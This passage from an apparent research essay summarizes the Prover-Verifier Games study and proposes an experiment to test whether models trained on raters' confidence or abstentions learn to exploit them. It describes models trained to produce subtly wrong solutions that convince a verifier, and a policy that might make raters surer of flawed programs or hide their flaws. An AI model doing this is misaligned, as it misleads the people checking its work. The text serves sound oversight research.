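A developer could instead try to make the policy's errors easier to see. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using grade-school math problems with known answers. They trained a small AI "verifier" to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They then trained a larger model in two roles, rewarding it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in one role and subtly wrong solutions in the other. They retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process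 over several rounds.

The researchers also asked 75 people to judge solutions as true or false within 45 seconds, and collected about 16,000 judgments. Training the model only for correct answers helped it solve more problems, but people judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly as training went on. When training with the verifier, people judged the honest role's solutions more accurately and quickly from round to round. By the end, they could check these solutions about as well as those from before training. The model also solved more problems than it had before training, though fewer than the model trained only for correctness.

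In another version, the researchers rewarded the model only for the verifier's score. This is the closest the study comes to training on a rater's confidence, since the score reflects how correct a solution looks to the verifier. The model learned to produce convincing wrong solutions, and the researchers stopped each round once its accuracy dropped below 20%. After they retrained the verifier on these solutions, the model generally needed more training to fall below 20% again. People did not become significantly better at judging the solutions, but only ten people took part, and the researchers think the test may have been flawed.

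The study suggests that repeated correction can make exploitation harder, but the correction required gold labels for every problem. Participants could not state their confidence or abstain, and their verdicts did not affect the training.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a policy on people's confidence marks or abstentions and then tested whether it learned to exploit them. Some developers exclude examples that raters declined to label, but that alone doesn't show what the policy learned.

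An experiment could answer the question with programs, because a large set of tests provides gold labels cheaply. Researchers would train four copies of the same model, each with a different treatment of the labels:

- verdicts alone, with no option to abstain
- verdicts weighted by confidence
- abstentions discarded
- abstentions counted as rejections

Training would run for at least three rounds, and raters would label the latest outputs in each one. The researchers would pay raters by a proper scoring rule, with a fair payment for abstaining, and would not tell them which copy wrote each program. Each round would also include some programs from the original model, to check whether the raters themselves were changing.

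After each round, a separate group of raters would judge correct and wrong programs from all four copies, using the same form for each. Otherwise, a copy whose raters could abstain might seem to produce fewer false approvals only because those raters gave fewer verdicts. If confidence weights reduced false approvals in the first round but not in the third, the policy would probably have learned to get around them. If AUROC2 for approvals fell at the same time, that would suggest the policy had made raters surer of wrong programs. If raters abstained more often on wrong programs when the developer discarded abstentions, the policy was probably hiding the flaws in its programs.

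The main obstacle is rater time. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false approval rates of 48% and 38%, raters would need to check about 380 wrong programs per copy, which takes 63 hours per copy at ten minutes a program. Training labels would take far longer, since 2,000 per copy in each of three rounds would require 4,000 hours in total. Researchers could start by replacing the raters with a small AI model that can run only a few tests per program. That would show whether a policy learns to exploit the AI model's doubts, but people's doubts might be easier or harder to exploit.
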